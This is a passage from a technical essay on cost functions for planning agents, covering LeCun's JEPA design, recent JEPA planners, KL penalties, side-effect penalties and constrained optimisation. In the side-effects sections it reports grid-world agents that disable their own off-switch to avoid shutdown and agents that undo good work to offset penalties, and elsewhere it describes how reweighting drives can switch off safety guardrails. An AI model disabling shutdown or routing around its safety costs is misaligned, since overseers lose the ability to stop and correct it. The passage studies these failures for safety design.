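| Critic, TC | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
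| Sum, C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The plan's real cost is 6, but its score is 12 because the same 6 is counted twice, once as the intrinsic cost of s₃ and once as the critic's forecast at s₂. A better critic, one that predicts the total of all later costs, increases the overcounting. It returns 6 at both s₁ and s₂, which raises the score to 18. With such a critic, a cost in the tenth state of a plan counts ten times.

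With the one-step critic, the sum counts the cost of the first predicted state once and every later cost twice, because it includes no earlier state from which the critic could forecast the first cost. This can change the order of the plans, whereas doubling every cost would not. Suppose the robot can either bump over a kerb now, with costs of 5, 0 and 0, or go round and cross some mud later, with costs of 0, 0 and 3. Going round is better, with a total cost of 3 against 5. With the one-step critic, however, going round scores 6 and the kerb still scores 5, so the robot takes the kerb.

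The remedy is to use the critic only at the end of the plan, as the truck controller did:

score = IC(s₁) + IC(s₂) + IC(s₃) + TC(s₃)

This gives 6 for the first plan, and 5 and 3 for the robot's two options. The critic should then predict the total of all later costs, because no other part of the score includes them. LeCun's text is compatible with this reading, since he writes that the total is "generally" a sum over time steps and wants the critic to anticipate long-term outcomes with little use of the world model.

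Unlike forecasts, subgoal measures can be added at every step without counting any cost twice. For example, a network that checks whether the nut is on the screw scores only the current state. The formulas are flawed because they put forecasts and subgoal measures in the same term, although a forecast should be added only at the last step.

In the caption to his diagram of critic training, LeCun gives a second version of the training rule, which fits C(sₜ) to the later intrinsic cost, while the main text fits TC(sₜ). Under the caption's rule, C would be 0, 6 and 0 in the three-state example. These values add up to the correct 6, but the sum would leave out the cost of the first state. The caption may contain a mistake.

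### Fixed drives with adjustable weights

The configurator can change a drive's influence on the agent even when the drive's function is fixed. Suppose the delivery robot's collision drive assigns a cost of 50 to hitting someone's ankle. Squeezing through a queue would save the robot 4 minutes, each worth 1, with a 10% chance of a hit. If the drive's weight u is 1, the expected collision cost is 5, which is more than the 4 it would save, so the robot waits. If the configurator lowers u to 0.5, the expected cost falls to 2.5 and the robot pushes through. With u = 0, it would push through any crowd. The collision function returns 50 for every hit in all three cases.

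LeCun recommends simple weights for the intrinsic cost because more complex adjustments could make it hard to control the basic drives, including the terms that serve as safety guardrails. But even simple weights can switch a guardrail off. The configurator, which sets these weights, is also the module he describes least. He calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

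How the configurator weights the drives will depend on how it is trained. If training favours low energy and the costs are never negative, the configurator can minimise the energy by setting every weight to zero. If training favours finished tasks, the configurator will tend to lower the weight of any drive that slows the work down, as the collision drive does in a queue. Designers could remove both incentives by judging the configurator on the intrinsic cost computed with fixed reference weights. But those weights would then define the agent's fixed cost, and the designers would have to choose them.

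Setting a minimum value for each u would not be enough to protect a drive, because the agent compares totals, and a drive also loses influence when other terms grow. With the collision weight held at 1, the configurator could multiply the weight on time by ten. Saving 4 minutes would then lower the total by 40, which outweighs an expected collision cost of 5. Raising the weights v could have the same effect, and so could the critic, because the formulas don't limit how large its output can be. To protect a guardrail inside a sum, designers would need to set a minimum for its weight and a maximum for every term that competes with it. Alternatively, they could use a hard constraint outside the sum.

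Drives such as hunger can vary without a configurator, because the output of a fixed function can depend on the battery charge. Designers could therefore keep the weights on damage and collisions constant and let the configurator adjust only the others.

### A fixed function on a changing representation

The intrinsic cost takes its input from a perception module that continues to learn. In LeCun's design, perception and the world model form a *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An *encoder* turns each observation into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. A predictor uses the current representation and an action to predict the next representation. The training error is the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one, so the model doesn't have to predict the observation itself.

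LeCun's example is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the roadside trees as well as the car, while a JEPA can leave out the trees and keep the car's position and speed. If the observation does not determine which way the car will turn, the predictor can take an extra input, called a latent variable, that represents left or right.

Minimizing the prediction error alone would not work, because an encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by returning the same numbers for every image. Researchers call this *collapse*. VICReg, one method LeCun recommends, prevents it by adding two penalties, one for when a number in the representation hardly varies between examples and another for when two of the numbers are correlated.

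None of these criteria determines which number stands for what. Suppose an encoder returns two numbers, the first for heat and the second for brightness, and the designers define pain as ten times the first. For a hot stove in a dim kitchen, the encoder returns 0.9 and 0.2, so the pain is 9. Further training could swap the two numbers, and if the predictor changed to match, the training error would stay the same. But the robot's pain would now be 2 at the hot stove and 9 at a cool, sunny window. A clean swap is unlikely, but gradual changes in what the numbers stand for could have a similar effect, even though the pain function stays fixed.

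A JEPA can also discard information that a drive needs. If the first signs of a short circuit look like random flicker, training will push the encoder to leave them out, and no cost computed from the representation can then depend on them.

The risk is greater if perception learns from the cost. LeCun notes that the gradient of the energy can pass back through the perception module and the world model, for learning as well as for planning. A perception module trained to lower the energy could learn to represent hot stoves as cool. Designers would avoid this by training both modules only on prediction and using the gradient of the energy only to choose actions.

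To score the present state, designers can connect a drive directly to a sensor. A thermometer's scale does not depend on training, and many of LeCun's examples, such as force, heat and battery charge, are measurements of this kind. A future state has no sensor reading, so the world model would have to predict one as a separate output, such as a temperature in degrees. The prediction might be wrong, but its meaning would stay constant. LeCun does propose extra outputs of this sort, but to encourage the encoder to keep useful information. Freezing the encoder would also keep the meaning of its outputs constant, but would prevent it from learning about new kinds of scenes.

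### The JEPA planners of 2026

Researchers have built planners around JEPA world models. The basic version encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result has a representation close to the goal's, using the distance between the two as the cost. This cost can mislead the planner because two pictures can look alike even though a wall separates the places they show. Much recent work therefore tries to improve the distance measure.

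In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (January 2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, trained an encoder so that the distance between its representations of a state and a goal matches the state's value. Each step on which the agent is not at the goal has a cost of 1, so the value of a state is the discounted number of steps still to go.

The training data for each environment was 1,000 random trajectories, which rarely take the shortest route between two states. Averaging over them would make most goals seem too far away, so the training loss gives more weight to cases where a state was closer to the goal than the encoder had estimated. This moves the estimate towards the length of the shortest routes in the data.

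Destrade and colleagues tested the planner in a square divided by a wall with a door, once with small movements and once with large ones, and in mazes with layouts the model was not trained on. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, out of 200 for each wall task and 80 for the maze.

| How the encoder was trained | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| On prediction, with variance and covariance penalties | 55% | 89% | 54% |
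| On value, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| On value, quasi-distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| On value and prediction together, quasi-distance | 61% | 85% | 43% |

A quasi-distance can differ depending on the direction, as travel time does on a hill. It gave the best results in every environment, although the evidence from the maze is weak, since the difference between 63% and 54% of 80 attempts is only about seven attempts. The encoder did better when it was trained first, on value alone, and the predictor was trained afterwards.

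The learned values were least reliable far from the goal, partly because of discounting. With γ = 0.9, a state 10 steps from the goal has a cost of 6.51 and a state 11 steps away has a cost of 6.86, a difference of 0.35. Between 40 and 41 steps, the difference is only 0.015, so a small error in the network's estimates can reverse the order of the two states. Destrade and colleagues used a discount factor closer to 1, which makes the differences shrink more slowly with distance. They suggest adding higher levels of representation for longer distances.

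*Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) builds on LeWM, a small JEPA world model that learns from pixels. LeWM scores a plan only by the squared distance between its predicted end point and the goal, so two plans with the same predicted end point get the same score even if one is much more likely to fail. Traj-LeWM adds a learned cost for the whole path. At each step, a network computes a number from the current representation, its change, its difference from the goal and the time elapsed. The path cost is the average of these numbers.

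The network learned from pairs of paths to assign a lower cost to an expert's path than to a worse one. The worse path was the expert's path with the wrong goal, the expert's path with noise added between its two ends, or a failed attempt by the planner. To collect failures, Huang and colleagues ran the planner on 200 problems after each round of training. Some comparisons also trained the encoder. The table shows success rates in per cent on four simulated tasks: two that involve moving objects, one with a jointed arm and one with a doorway between two rooms.

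| Encoder trained with path comparisons | Score used in planning | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (LeWM) | End point | 96 | 74 | 86 | 87 |
| Yes | End point | 98 | 80 | 84 | 94 |
| Yes | Path cost | 78 | 69 | 94 | 80 |
| Yes | Both | 99 | 88 | 93 | 94 |

The combined score beat LeWM on all four tasks, with the largest gain on Cube. On Two-Room, it did worse than DINO-WM, an older planner with a much larger pretrained encoder, which solved every problem. Huang and colleagues chose a different weight for the path cost on each task, from 0.5 to 0.8.

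The first two rows are relevant to the problem of changing representations. Both use the same formula, the squared distance from the goal, but their encoders were trained differently. Success rose by 6 percentage points on Cube and 7 on Two-Room, and fell by 2 on Reacher. A change in the encoder's training could also alter the behavior of a pain function that takes the encoder's output as input, even if nobody edited the function.

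On a real robot arm, Traj-LeWM succeeded in 14 of 20 short movements, and LeWM succeeded in 10. Collisions ended two of Traj-LeWM's runs and four of LeWM's. Huang and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence, which is reasonable given only 20 trials.

In November, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) reversed LeCun's arrangement in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*. They froze the encoder and the world model and trained only the cost. A small adapter network transforms the representations of the predicted state and the goal before the planner measures the distance between them. The world model still receives the original representations.

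The adapter learned from the planner's own attempts. The original distance works well close to a goal, so Mylonas and Spyropoulos began with starting points near the goal. When an attempt succeeded, they removed any loops from the route and trained the adapter to assign lower costs to later observations than to earlier ones. They also ranked observations from failed attempts by how close those observations were to successful routes. Then they moved the starting points farther from the goal and repeated the process. In their two-room environment, DotWall, this took 6,121 attempts. The method needed no map or shortest-path distances, but it required information about which attempts had succeeded.

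They then compared the two costs on 50 problems with goals that the adapter had not trained on, using the same starting points and planner settings for both. In DotWall, success rose from 54% to 98%. Most of the gain came from problems where the ball had to reach the other room. The planner solved 6 of these 25 problems with the original distance and 24 with the adapted one. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 82% to 96%.

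When the wall and door moved to new positions, the adapted cost agreed with the true travel distance on 85.8% of pairs of positions, compared with 71.9% for the original cost. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not test planning in those layouts. They warn that the number of starting points needed grows quickly in tasks with more dimensions than a ball's position.

None of the three systems contains a fixed intrinsic cost. Destrade and colleagues use a fixed formula, a cost of 1 per step away from the goal, but the goal changes with each assignment, so this is a task cost. The end-point distance in LeWM is a task cost for the same reason. The path cost and the adapter are learned and also depend on the goal. No term in any of these scores represents damage, battery charge or curiosity. When the robot arm collided with something, the planner had no built-in equivalent of pain to penalize the collision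 in advance, although training on expert examples may have led the path cost to penalize some collisions. Other JEPA planners do include safety constraints.

The three systems therefore support one part of LeCun's proposal, planning with a learned world model and a learned cost. They do not test how a hardwired drive works alongside a critic, or how a configurator should weigh the two. Their planners also search by random sampling, whereas LeCun hoped to use the gradient of the cost to choose actions.

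A drive would be easy to add to the frozen system of Mylonas and Spyropoulos. Its world model predicts the ball's position along with the visual representation, and in the maze it also predicts the ball's velocity. A fixed cost on high speed could use the predicted velocity directly, and the cost's meaning would not change as the adapter learned.

### AMI Labs

LeCun is developing world models at his company, AMI Labs. He told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years, and raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. AMI Labs describes its world models in terms close to the 2022 paper. It says they make predictions in representation space, and that agents use them to plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". The company does not specify whether these guardrails are drives added together in a sum or hard constraints.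 It lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare among its target uses and promises open publication. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

A planner of this kind searches for actions that lower its cost, so it accomplishes its goal only if the cost measures the goal correctly and the search succeeds. LeCun makes a stronger claim for the safety of such systems. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he said that people can give them goals and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". In DotWall, the planner with the original distance searched for a low cost in all 50 tests, but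 the ball never reached the goal in 23 of them.

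## Costs attached to the agent's own actions

In LeCun's design, an action incurs a cost only if it leads to a costly state. Many other agents also have an immediate cost c(s,a) that depends on the action itself. The cart's r·u² and the truck's penalties for braking and changing lane were costs of this kind. Designers use action costs to save effort, keep an agent close to behavior they already know, limit side effects and discourage acts they consider wrong.

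### Effort and resources

A robot's joint that turns at speed ω with torque (twisting force) τ delivers a mechanical power of τω. A common energy penalty adds this up over the joints:

c = w(|τ₁ω₁| + |τ₂ω₂| + …)

A knee that turns at ω = 3 radians per second with a torque of τ = 20 newton-metres uses 60 watts. A penalty on this power favours smooth gaits, because stamping and jerking use power without getting the robot anywhere sooner. But the penalty is zero for a joint that pushes without turning. A robot that holds a heavy parcel at arm's length has ω = 0, yet its motors heat up and drain the battery. Designers can penalize τ² instead, which roughly tracks that heat. If the penalty's weight w is too high, the robot scores better by standing still than by walking.

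An agent built on a language model spends tokens (the fragments of text that the model reads and writes), time and calls to tools such as web search. Sagar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Harness Search*, put a price on most of these. Their system, SHIFT, designs a *harness* for each query, meaning a set of agents with their instructions, their tools and the order in which they pass results on. Its reward is

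R = 1.5u − 0.5 − (0.15·tokens + 0.10·time + 0.10·tools + 0.08·agents + 0.15·timeout)

Here u is 1 if the harness solves the task and 0 if it fails, and each charge in the brackets lies between 0 and 1. The token charge is t/(t + ρ), where t is the number of tokens used and ρ is a reference amount for the benchmark. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, ρ is 300,000, so the charge is 0.5 at 300,000 tokens and 0.75 at 900,000. SHIFT then rescales R to a utility between 0 and 1.

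The weighted charges add up to at most 0.58, so a solved task has a utility of at least 0.71 and a failed one at most 0.25. Sagar and colleagues conclude that success always dominates, which is true once the result is known. But SHIFT has to choose a harness beforehand, when success is only probable. Suppose a large harness for a GAIA question uses three agents, three types of tool, 300,000 tokens and 200 seconds, while a small one uses one agent, one type of tool, 100,000 tokens and 50 seconds. Their charges come to 0.198 and 0.074. After rescaling, the lower charges give the small harness a utility advantage of 0.062, while success adds 0.75. The small harness therefore has the higher expected utility unless the large one is at least 8 percentage points more likely to succeed.

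In the training runs, harnesses with four or more agents were 9 percentage points more accurate than single agents on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages. But they used 13 times as many tokens, and their utility was 0.03 lower. On OfficeQA, which asks about US Treasury documents, they were 50 points more accurate than single agents, and their utility was 0.27 higher.

SHIFT uses a small language model to predict each candidate harness's utility, then runs only the chosen harness. The model was trained on harnesses that Sagar and colleagues had run, so the charges affect the choice through a learned value. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, with token use relative to a single direct answer.

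| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, the strongest competitor | 72.7% | 40.8× |
| SHIFT, harness most visited in its search | 79.9% | 84.3× |
| SHIFT, harness with the highest predicted utility | 74.5% | 27.7× |
| SHIFT, adding whichever single part looks best next | 60.2% | 5.3× |

Choosing by predicted utility used a third of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Most of that loss came from OfficeQA, where accuracy fell from 59.3% to 39.0%, though on only 41 test questions. The method in the last row has the weakness of any planner that looks only one step ahead. An extra agent adds to the cost immediately, but it may be useful only after it has the right tools.

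The formula assigns no cost to anything it does not measure. SHIFT's tool charge depends on how many types of tool a harness may use, not on how often it uses them. An agent with web search could send one query or a thousand for the same tool charge. The extra queries would add to its cost only through the tokens and time they use, and not through the load they put on the websites it visits.

### Departure from a default policy

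Designers who trust an existing policy can charge an agent for behaving differently from it. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, between the agent's policy π and the default policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(a)·ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The sum runs over all the actions, and the agent maximizes its expected reward minus β·KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty became a standard part of training language models on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that to build InstructGPT, an early assistant, OpenAI trained a reward model on people's preferences and then trained the language model on that reward minus a KL penalty. The default policy was a frozen reference model. A reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data, and the penalty discourages the language model from producing such text. The fixed formula therefore constrains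 a learned reward, whereas in LeCun's design a learned critic extends a fixed cost.

Suppose the reference model answers a question plainly 90% of the time and with flattery 10% of the time, and the reward model scores flattery 2 points higher. If the new model flatters half the time, its expected reward rises by 0.8, and its KL is

0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

The change is worth making at β = 1 but not at β = 5, where the penalty is 2.6. The best policy is found by multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives 45% flattery at β = 1 and 14% at β = 5. The penalty reduces the effect of the reward model's mistake but doesn't remove it.

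KL also measures changes in probability, whatever their consequences. If the reference model assigns two wordings equal probability, the penalty for switching between them is the same whether they are "large" and "big" or "take with food" and "take without food". The new model can keep any bad habit of the reference model without penalty, because doing so doesn't depart from the default.

Developers are currently divided over the penalty. Many now use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average, so it needs no critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the KL penalty in the GRPO objective for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) and *iGRPO* (2026) also include it in their objectives. *iGRPO* estimates it token by token as ρ − ln ρ − 1, where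 ρ is π₀/π. In the flattery example, if each answer were a single token, the estimate would be 0.81 for flattery and 0.21 for a plain answer. The average is 0.51, which equals the KL.

Other developers have dropped the penalty. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets β to 0, citing evidence that models can perform better without it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because the two processors used did not have enough memory to hold both the reference model and the model being trained. Both recipes still limit the size of each update, but many small updates can add up to a large change. Dropping the penalty is easiest to defend when an automatic checker marks the answers, since there is no learned reward model to exploit. However, without the penalty, nothing discourages drift in whatever the checker ignores, such as the model's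 tone.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) still calls the penalty a key ingredient but finds a fault in how GRPO applies it. GRPO penalizes each token separately, so it under-penalizes a token that diverges little itself but leads to an unusual continuation. The paper proposes adding the divergence of later tokens to each token's penalty. In terms of the one-step rule, the original version had only the immediate cost c, and the correction adds the value of what follows.

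### Side effects

A robot that saves energy and behaves in a familiar way can still break a vase. Designers cannot list everything it might break, so researchers have looked for a general penalty based on how much an action changes what is possible afterwards.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count lost options. The reachability R(x;y) of state y from state x is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the journey takes, or 0 if the agent cannot get there. The penalty compares the new state s' with a *baseline* state b, such as the one that would have resulted from doing nothing. It is the average, over all states y, of

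max(R(b;y) − R(s';y), 0)

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. But it would reach its maximum with the first irreversible act, so the agent would receive the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

*Attainable utility preservation*, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Each goal i has its own reward and its own action value Qᵢ, where a higher number is better. The penalty for action a is

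Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,no-op)|

where "no-op" means doing nothing for one step. The agent divides this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s,no-op), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward. The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking things interferes with so many goals that even random ones will register it.

### A small grid with numbers

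A robot at square A has to reach square C. Square B holds a vase, which breaks if the robot enters. Each move costs 0.1, and the robot stays switched on after it reaches C.

| A (start) | B (vase) | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The short route through B takes two moves and the route around it takes four, so without a penalty the robot breaks the vase to save 0.2.

A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. There are 5 states with the vase intact, since the robot can't be on B without breaking it, and 6 with it broken. With γ = 1, all 11 are reachable while the vase is intact. Entering B makes the 5 intact-vase states permanently unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 5/11, or 0.45. Going around B makes no states unreachable, so the robot takes that route if the weight on the penalty is above 0.44.

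The example for attainable utility preservation uses two auxiliary goals and γ = 0.9. One goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the vase intact, and the other gives 1 for every step that ends on F.

| First action from A | Q for the vase | Q for F | Penalty | Penalty after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to D | 10 | 8.1 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Move to B | 0 | 8.1 | 10.81 | 0.63 |

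Moving to D is harmless but has a small penalty, because it brings the robot nearer to F and the formula penalizes gains as well as losses. The scaled penalties total 0.20 for the detour and 0.74 for the short route, so the robot takes the detour if λ is above 0.37.

These numbers assume that the robot knows the true Q values, but in practice it has to learn them. If it had never seen a broken vase, its estimate for the vase goal might stay at 10 after a move to B, and the penalty would be 0.05, the same as for the harmless move to D. The formula is fixed, but it gives the wrong penalty when the learned values are wrong. Relative reachability also depends on learning, since Krakovna and colleagues' agents used the moves they had already made to work out which states were reachable. A robot may therefore have to break a few vases before either penalty prevents further breakage.

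### What the agent compares itself with

| Baseline | The new state is compared with | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the outset | The agent prevents changes that others cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed effects |

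Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to expose these faults. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. When the starting state is the baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a lost option, so agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, they scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

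In another grid, the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. With the inaction baseline, the vase breaks in the comparison world, so a safe vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*. Again, an agent with no penalty did better, scoring 0.98.

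The stepwise baseline avoids both faults because it charges each change once, when the agent makes it. But it can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The remedy is to use a model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action, and to compare that with what would happen if it had also done nothing in that step.

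Doing nothing is also a poor standard of comparison when it would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the agent released the controls. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no loss.

A penalty can count gains in what the agent is able to do, as well as losses. In a third grid, the agent will be switched off before it reaches its goal unless it disables the off-switch. Staying on preserves the agent's options, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch. When Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability, which penalizes only losses, the agent disabled the switch. With their own penalty, which also counts gains, the agent left the switch alone. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making useful changes.

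### From grids to larger worlds

Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five grids with 30 random auxiliary goals. The version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests, while the original form of relative reachability passed three. In a test with a crate that the agent could push irreversibly into a corner, five random goals were enough. The penalty's weight, λ, had to be set carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable and raised the scaled penalty to 1, the same size as the reward, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

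Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight for each grid using a hidden score that already counted the side effects. Designers of a real robot would have no such score, so the results show which combinations can work but not how to set the weight.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), the agent played SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die on their own. Its only auxiliary goal was a number that a neural network, trained on random play, computed from the screen. The agent first learned a Q function for this goal, which the researchers froze before switching on the penalty. In the task with the most random change, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of the side effects. In a task where it removed red cells, the penalty cut side effects by only a quarter, and a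 plain penalty on any change from the starting state did much better. Agents with that plain penalty usually earned no reward in the task with random change. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. At high values of λ, the agents stopped moving.

Attainable utility preservation protects only what the agent itself could do. If a delivery robot never uses a wheelchair ramp, blocking the ramp may leave all the robot's auxiliary values unchanged. *Be Considerate* (2021) discusses penalties that count other agents' abilities instead. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the Q values with scores from several overseers. They also adjust λ during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones.

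According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems. *POLAR* (2026) grades each tool call by how far later calls could undo it. A call that can be exactly reversed keeps its full weight, one that can be only partly undone gets less, and one that irreversibly uses something up gets 0. These grades come from annotations of the tools, so they don't depend on learned values, but someone has to annotate every tool and may overlook calls that seem harmless. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies tasks in which reading an item makes a later change impossible, whereas many evaluations treat an unnecessary read as a wasted call at worst.

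### Forbidden kinds of act

A designer who knows which acts are wrong can penalize them directly. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) compared such a penalty with a reward for good results. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, on the repeated *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

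One version of the model had a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and no penalty otherwise. Another was rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. The joint payoffs are then 6, 2 and 4. Both rewards favour cooperating with a cooperator, but they differ against a defector, where cooperating raises the joint payoff from 2 to 4 and the penalty is zero either way. The joint reward therefore favours cooperating even with a player who exploits the model, while the penalty does not discourage defecting in response.

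Both rewards worked in the training game, and moral training could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. In a summary with the same title, Tennant (2024) reports that the policy trained on the penalty carried over to four other two-player games better than the one trained on joint payoffs. This may be weaker evidence of moral understanding than it seems, because a model that always cooperates never incurs the penalty in any game, whereas the choice that maximizes the joint payoff depends on the game. The behaviour also failed to carry over when the researchers swapped the labels for the two moves, so the model had partly learned to prefer a label.

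Moral training can also use written dilemmas instead of games. *MoralReason* (2025) used them to shift one model towards utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their results, and another towards deontological ethics, which judges them by rules. The training did not work for virtue ethics, which the original model already favoured. Training on games can affect behaviour outside them too. In *Pedagogical Games* (2026), a language model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only after training on public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and not after training on two-player games of reciprocity, the family that includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

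In a matrix game, a program can detect a betrayal from two recorded moves. In other environments, another learned function usually identifies forbidden acts. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) describes text-adventure agents that rewrite each possible action as a short sentence beginning with "I". A language model trained on moral judgements scores the sentence, and a score past a fixed threshold marks the action as immoral. The model receives only this sentence, so "I open the valve." gets the same score whether the valve waters a garden or floods a mine.

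### Acts and their results

A pure cost on an act depends only on what the agent does, while a pure cost on a result depends only on the state that follows. Suppose a bicycle is blocking the delivery robot's path. The robot can push the bicycle over, nudge a bin that will roll into the bicycle and knock it over, or go round. Each minute costs 1. The designers can assign a cost of 50 either to pushing a bicycle or to a bicycle lying on the ground.

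| Option | Extra minutes | Total with a cost on pushing | Total with a cost on the fallen bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the bicycle | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Nudge the bin | 1 | 1 | 51 |
| Go round | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When pushing has a cost, the robot nudges the bin instead, and the bicycle still ends up on the ground. Raising the cost from 50 to 5,000, or banning pushing entirely, would not change this. An agent can avoid an act cost and still cause the harm whenever another action leads to the same result, isn't covered by the cost, and has a lower total cost than the harmless alternatives. Planning further ahead makes such actions easier to find. The other action may also be a request to another agent, or doing nothing. For example, a robot incurs no pushing cost by letting a bicycle roll into the canal when it could have caught it.

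The cost on the fallen bicycle deters the robot from these routes only if its world model predicts the fall. If the model doesn't include the fact that bins roll, the predicted cost of nudging one is 1. The main advantage of an act cost is that it doesn't depend on such predictions. The robot incurs the cost of a push even if it wrongly expects the bicycle to stay upright. A cost on results also applies to falls that the robot did not cause. If the wind has knocked a bicycle over, the robot may stop its delivery to pick it up. If the owner wants to lay the bicycle on the grass, the robot may interfere, as the agents in the sushi grid did.

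Attainable utility preservation combines features of both. It attaches a penalty to the robot's action but calculates it from what the action makes possible or impossible, so it can penalize the nudge to the bin as well as the push. This works only if the calculation extends far enough ahead to include the fall and at least one of the learned values changes when the bicycle falls. The robot would still receive no penalty for letting the bicycle roll into the canal, because the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

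## Penalties, hard constraints and ranked objectives

The agent adds every cost described so far into a sum, where enough task value can outweigh it. Designers who want a fixed cost to prevail can increase its weight, make it a condition that every plan must meet, or rank it above the task.

### What a penalty allows

A penalty sets an exchange rate between the task and whatever the penalty protects. Suppose a warehouse robot can save 12 units of task cost by crossing an aisle where someone is working. If the penalty for crossing is 10, the robot crosses, because it still saves 2 units overall. If the penalty is 15, it waits. But on a day when the shortcut saves 20, it crosses again, even though nobody decided to allow that exception.

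If the designers know that no shortcut can save more than 20, a penalty of 21 keeps the robot out of any aisle it knows to be occupied. Without a known limit on what a shortcut can save, no finite penalty is always enough. A huge penalty, however, can make the robot too cautious when it is unsure whether an aisle is occupied. With a penalty of 1,000,000 and a 0.1% chance that someone is behind the shelves, the expected penalty is 1,000, so the robot would avoid an aisle that is almost certainly empty.

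### Constraints and the Lagrange multiplier

A *Markov decision process* is the formal name for the kind of problem described so far, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second cost function d(s,a) and a limit D. The agent has to

minimize the expected total of c, while keeping the expected total of d at or below D.

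In the warehouse, d could be 1 for each crossing of an occupied aisle and 0 otherwise. Saving time can then no longer make up for crossings beyond the limit.

The usual way to solve such a problem turns the constraint back into a penalty, but leaves the size of the penalty open. The agent minimizes c + λd, where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the training program adjusts λ according to how often the agent breaks the rule:

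λ ← max(0, λ + η(expected total of d − D))

Suppose the aisle is occupied on 10 of every 100 trips, and D allows two crossings of the occupied aisle per 100 trips. Crossing would save 2 on one of those 10 trips, 4 on another, and so on up to 20. At λ = 10 the robot crosses five times, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises. It settles between 16 and 18, where only the two most valuable crossings are worth making. If all the savings then doubled, a robot with a fixed penalty of 17 would cross six times. Under the constraint, λ would rise above 32 and the robot would still cross twice. A fixed penalty therefore lets the number of violations change with the savings, while this kind of constraint adjusts the penalty to keep that number at the limit.

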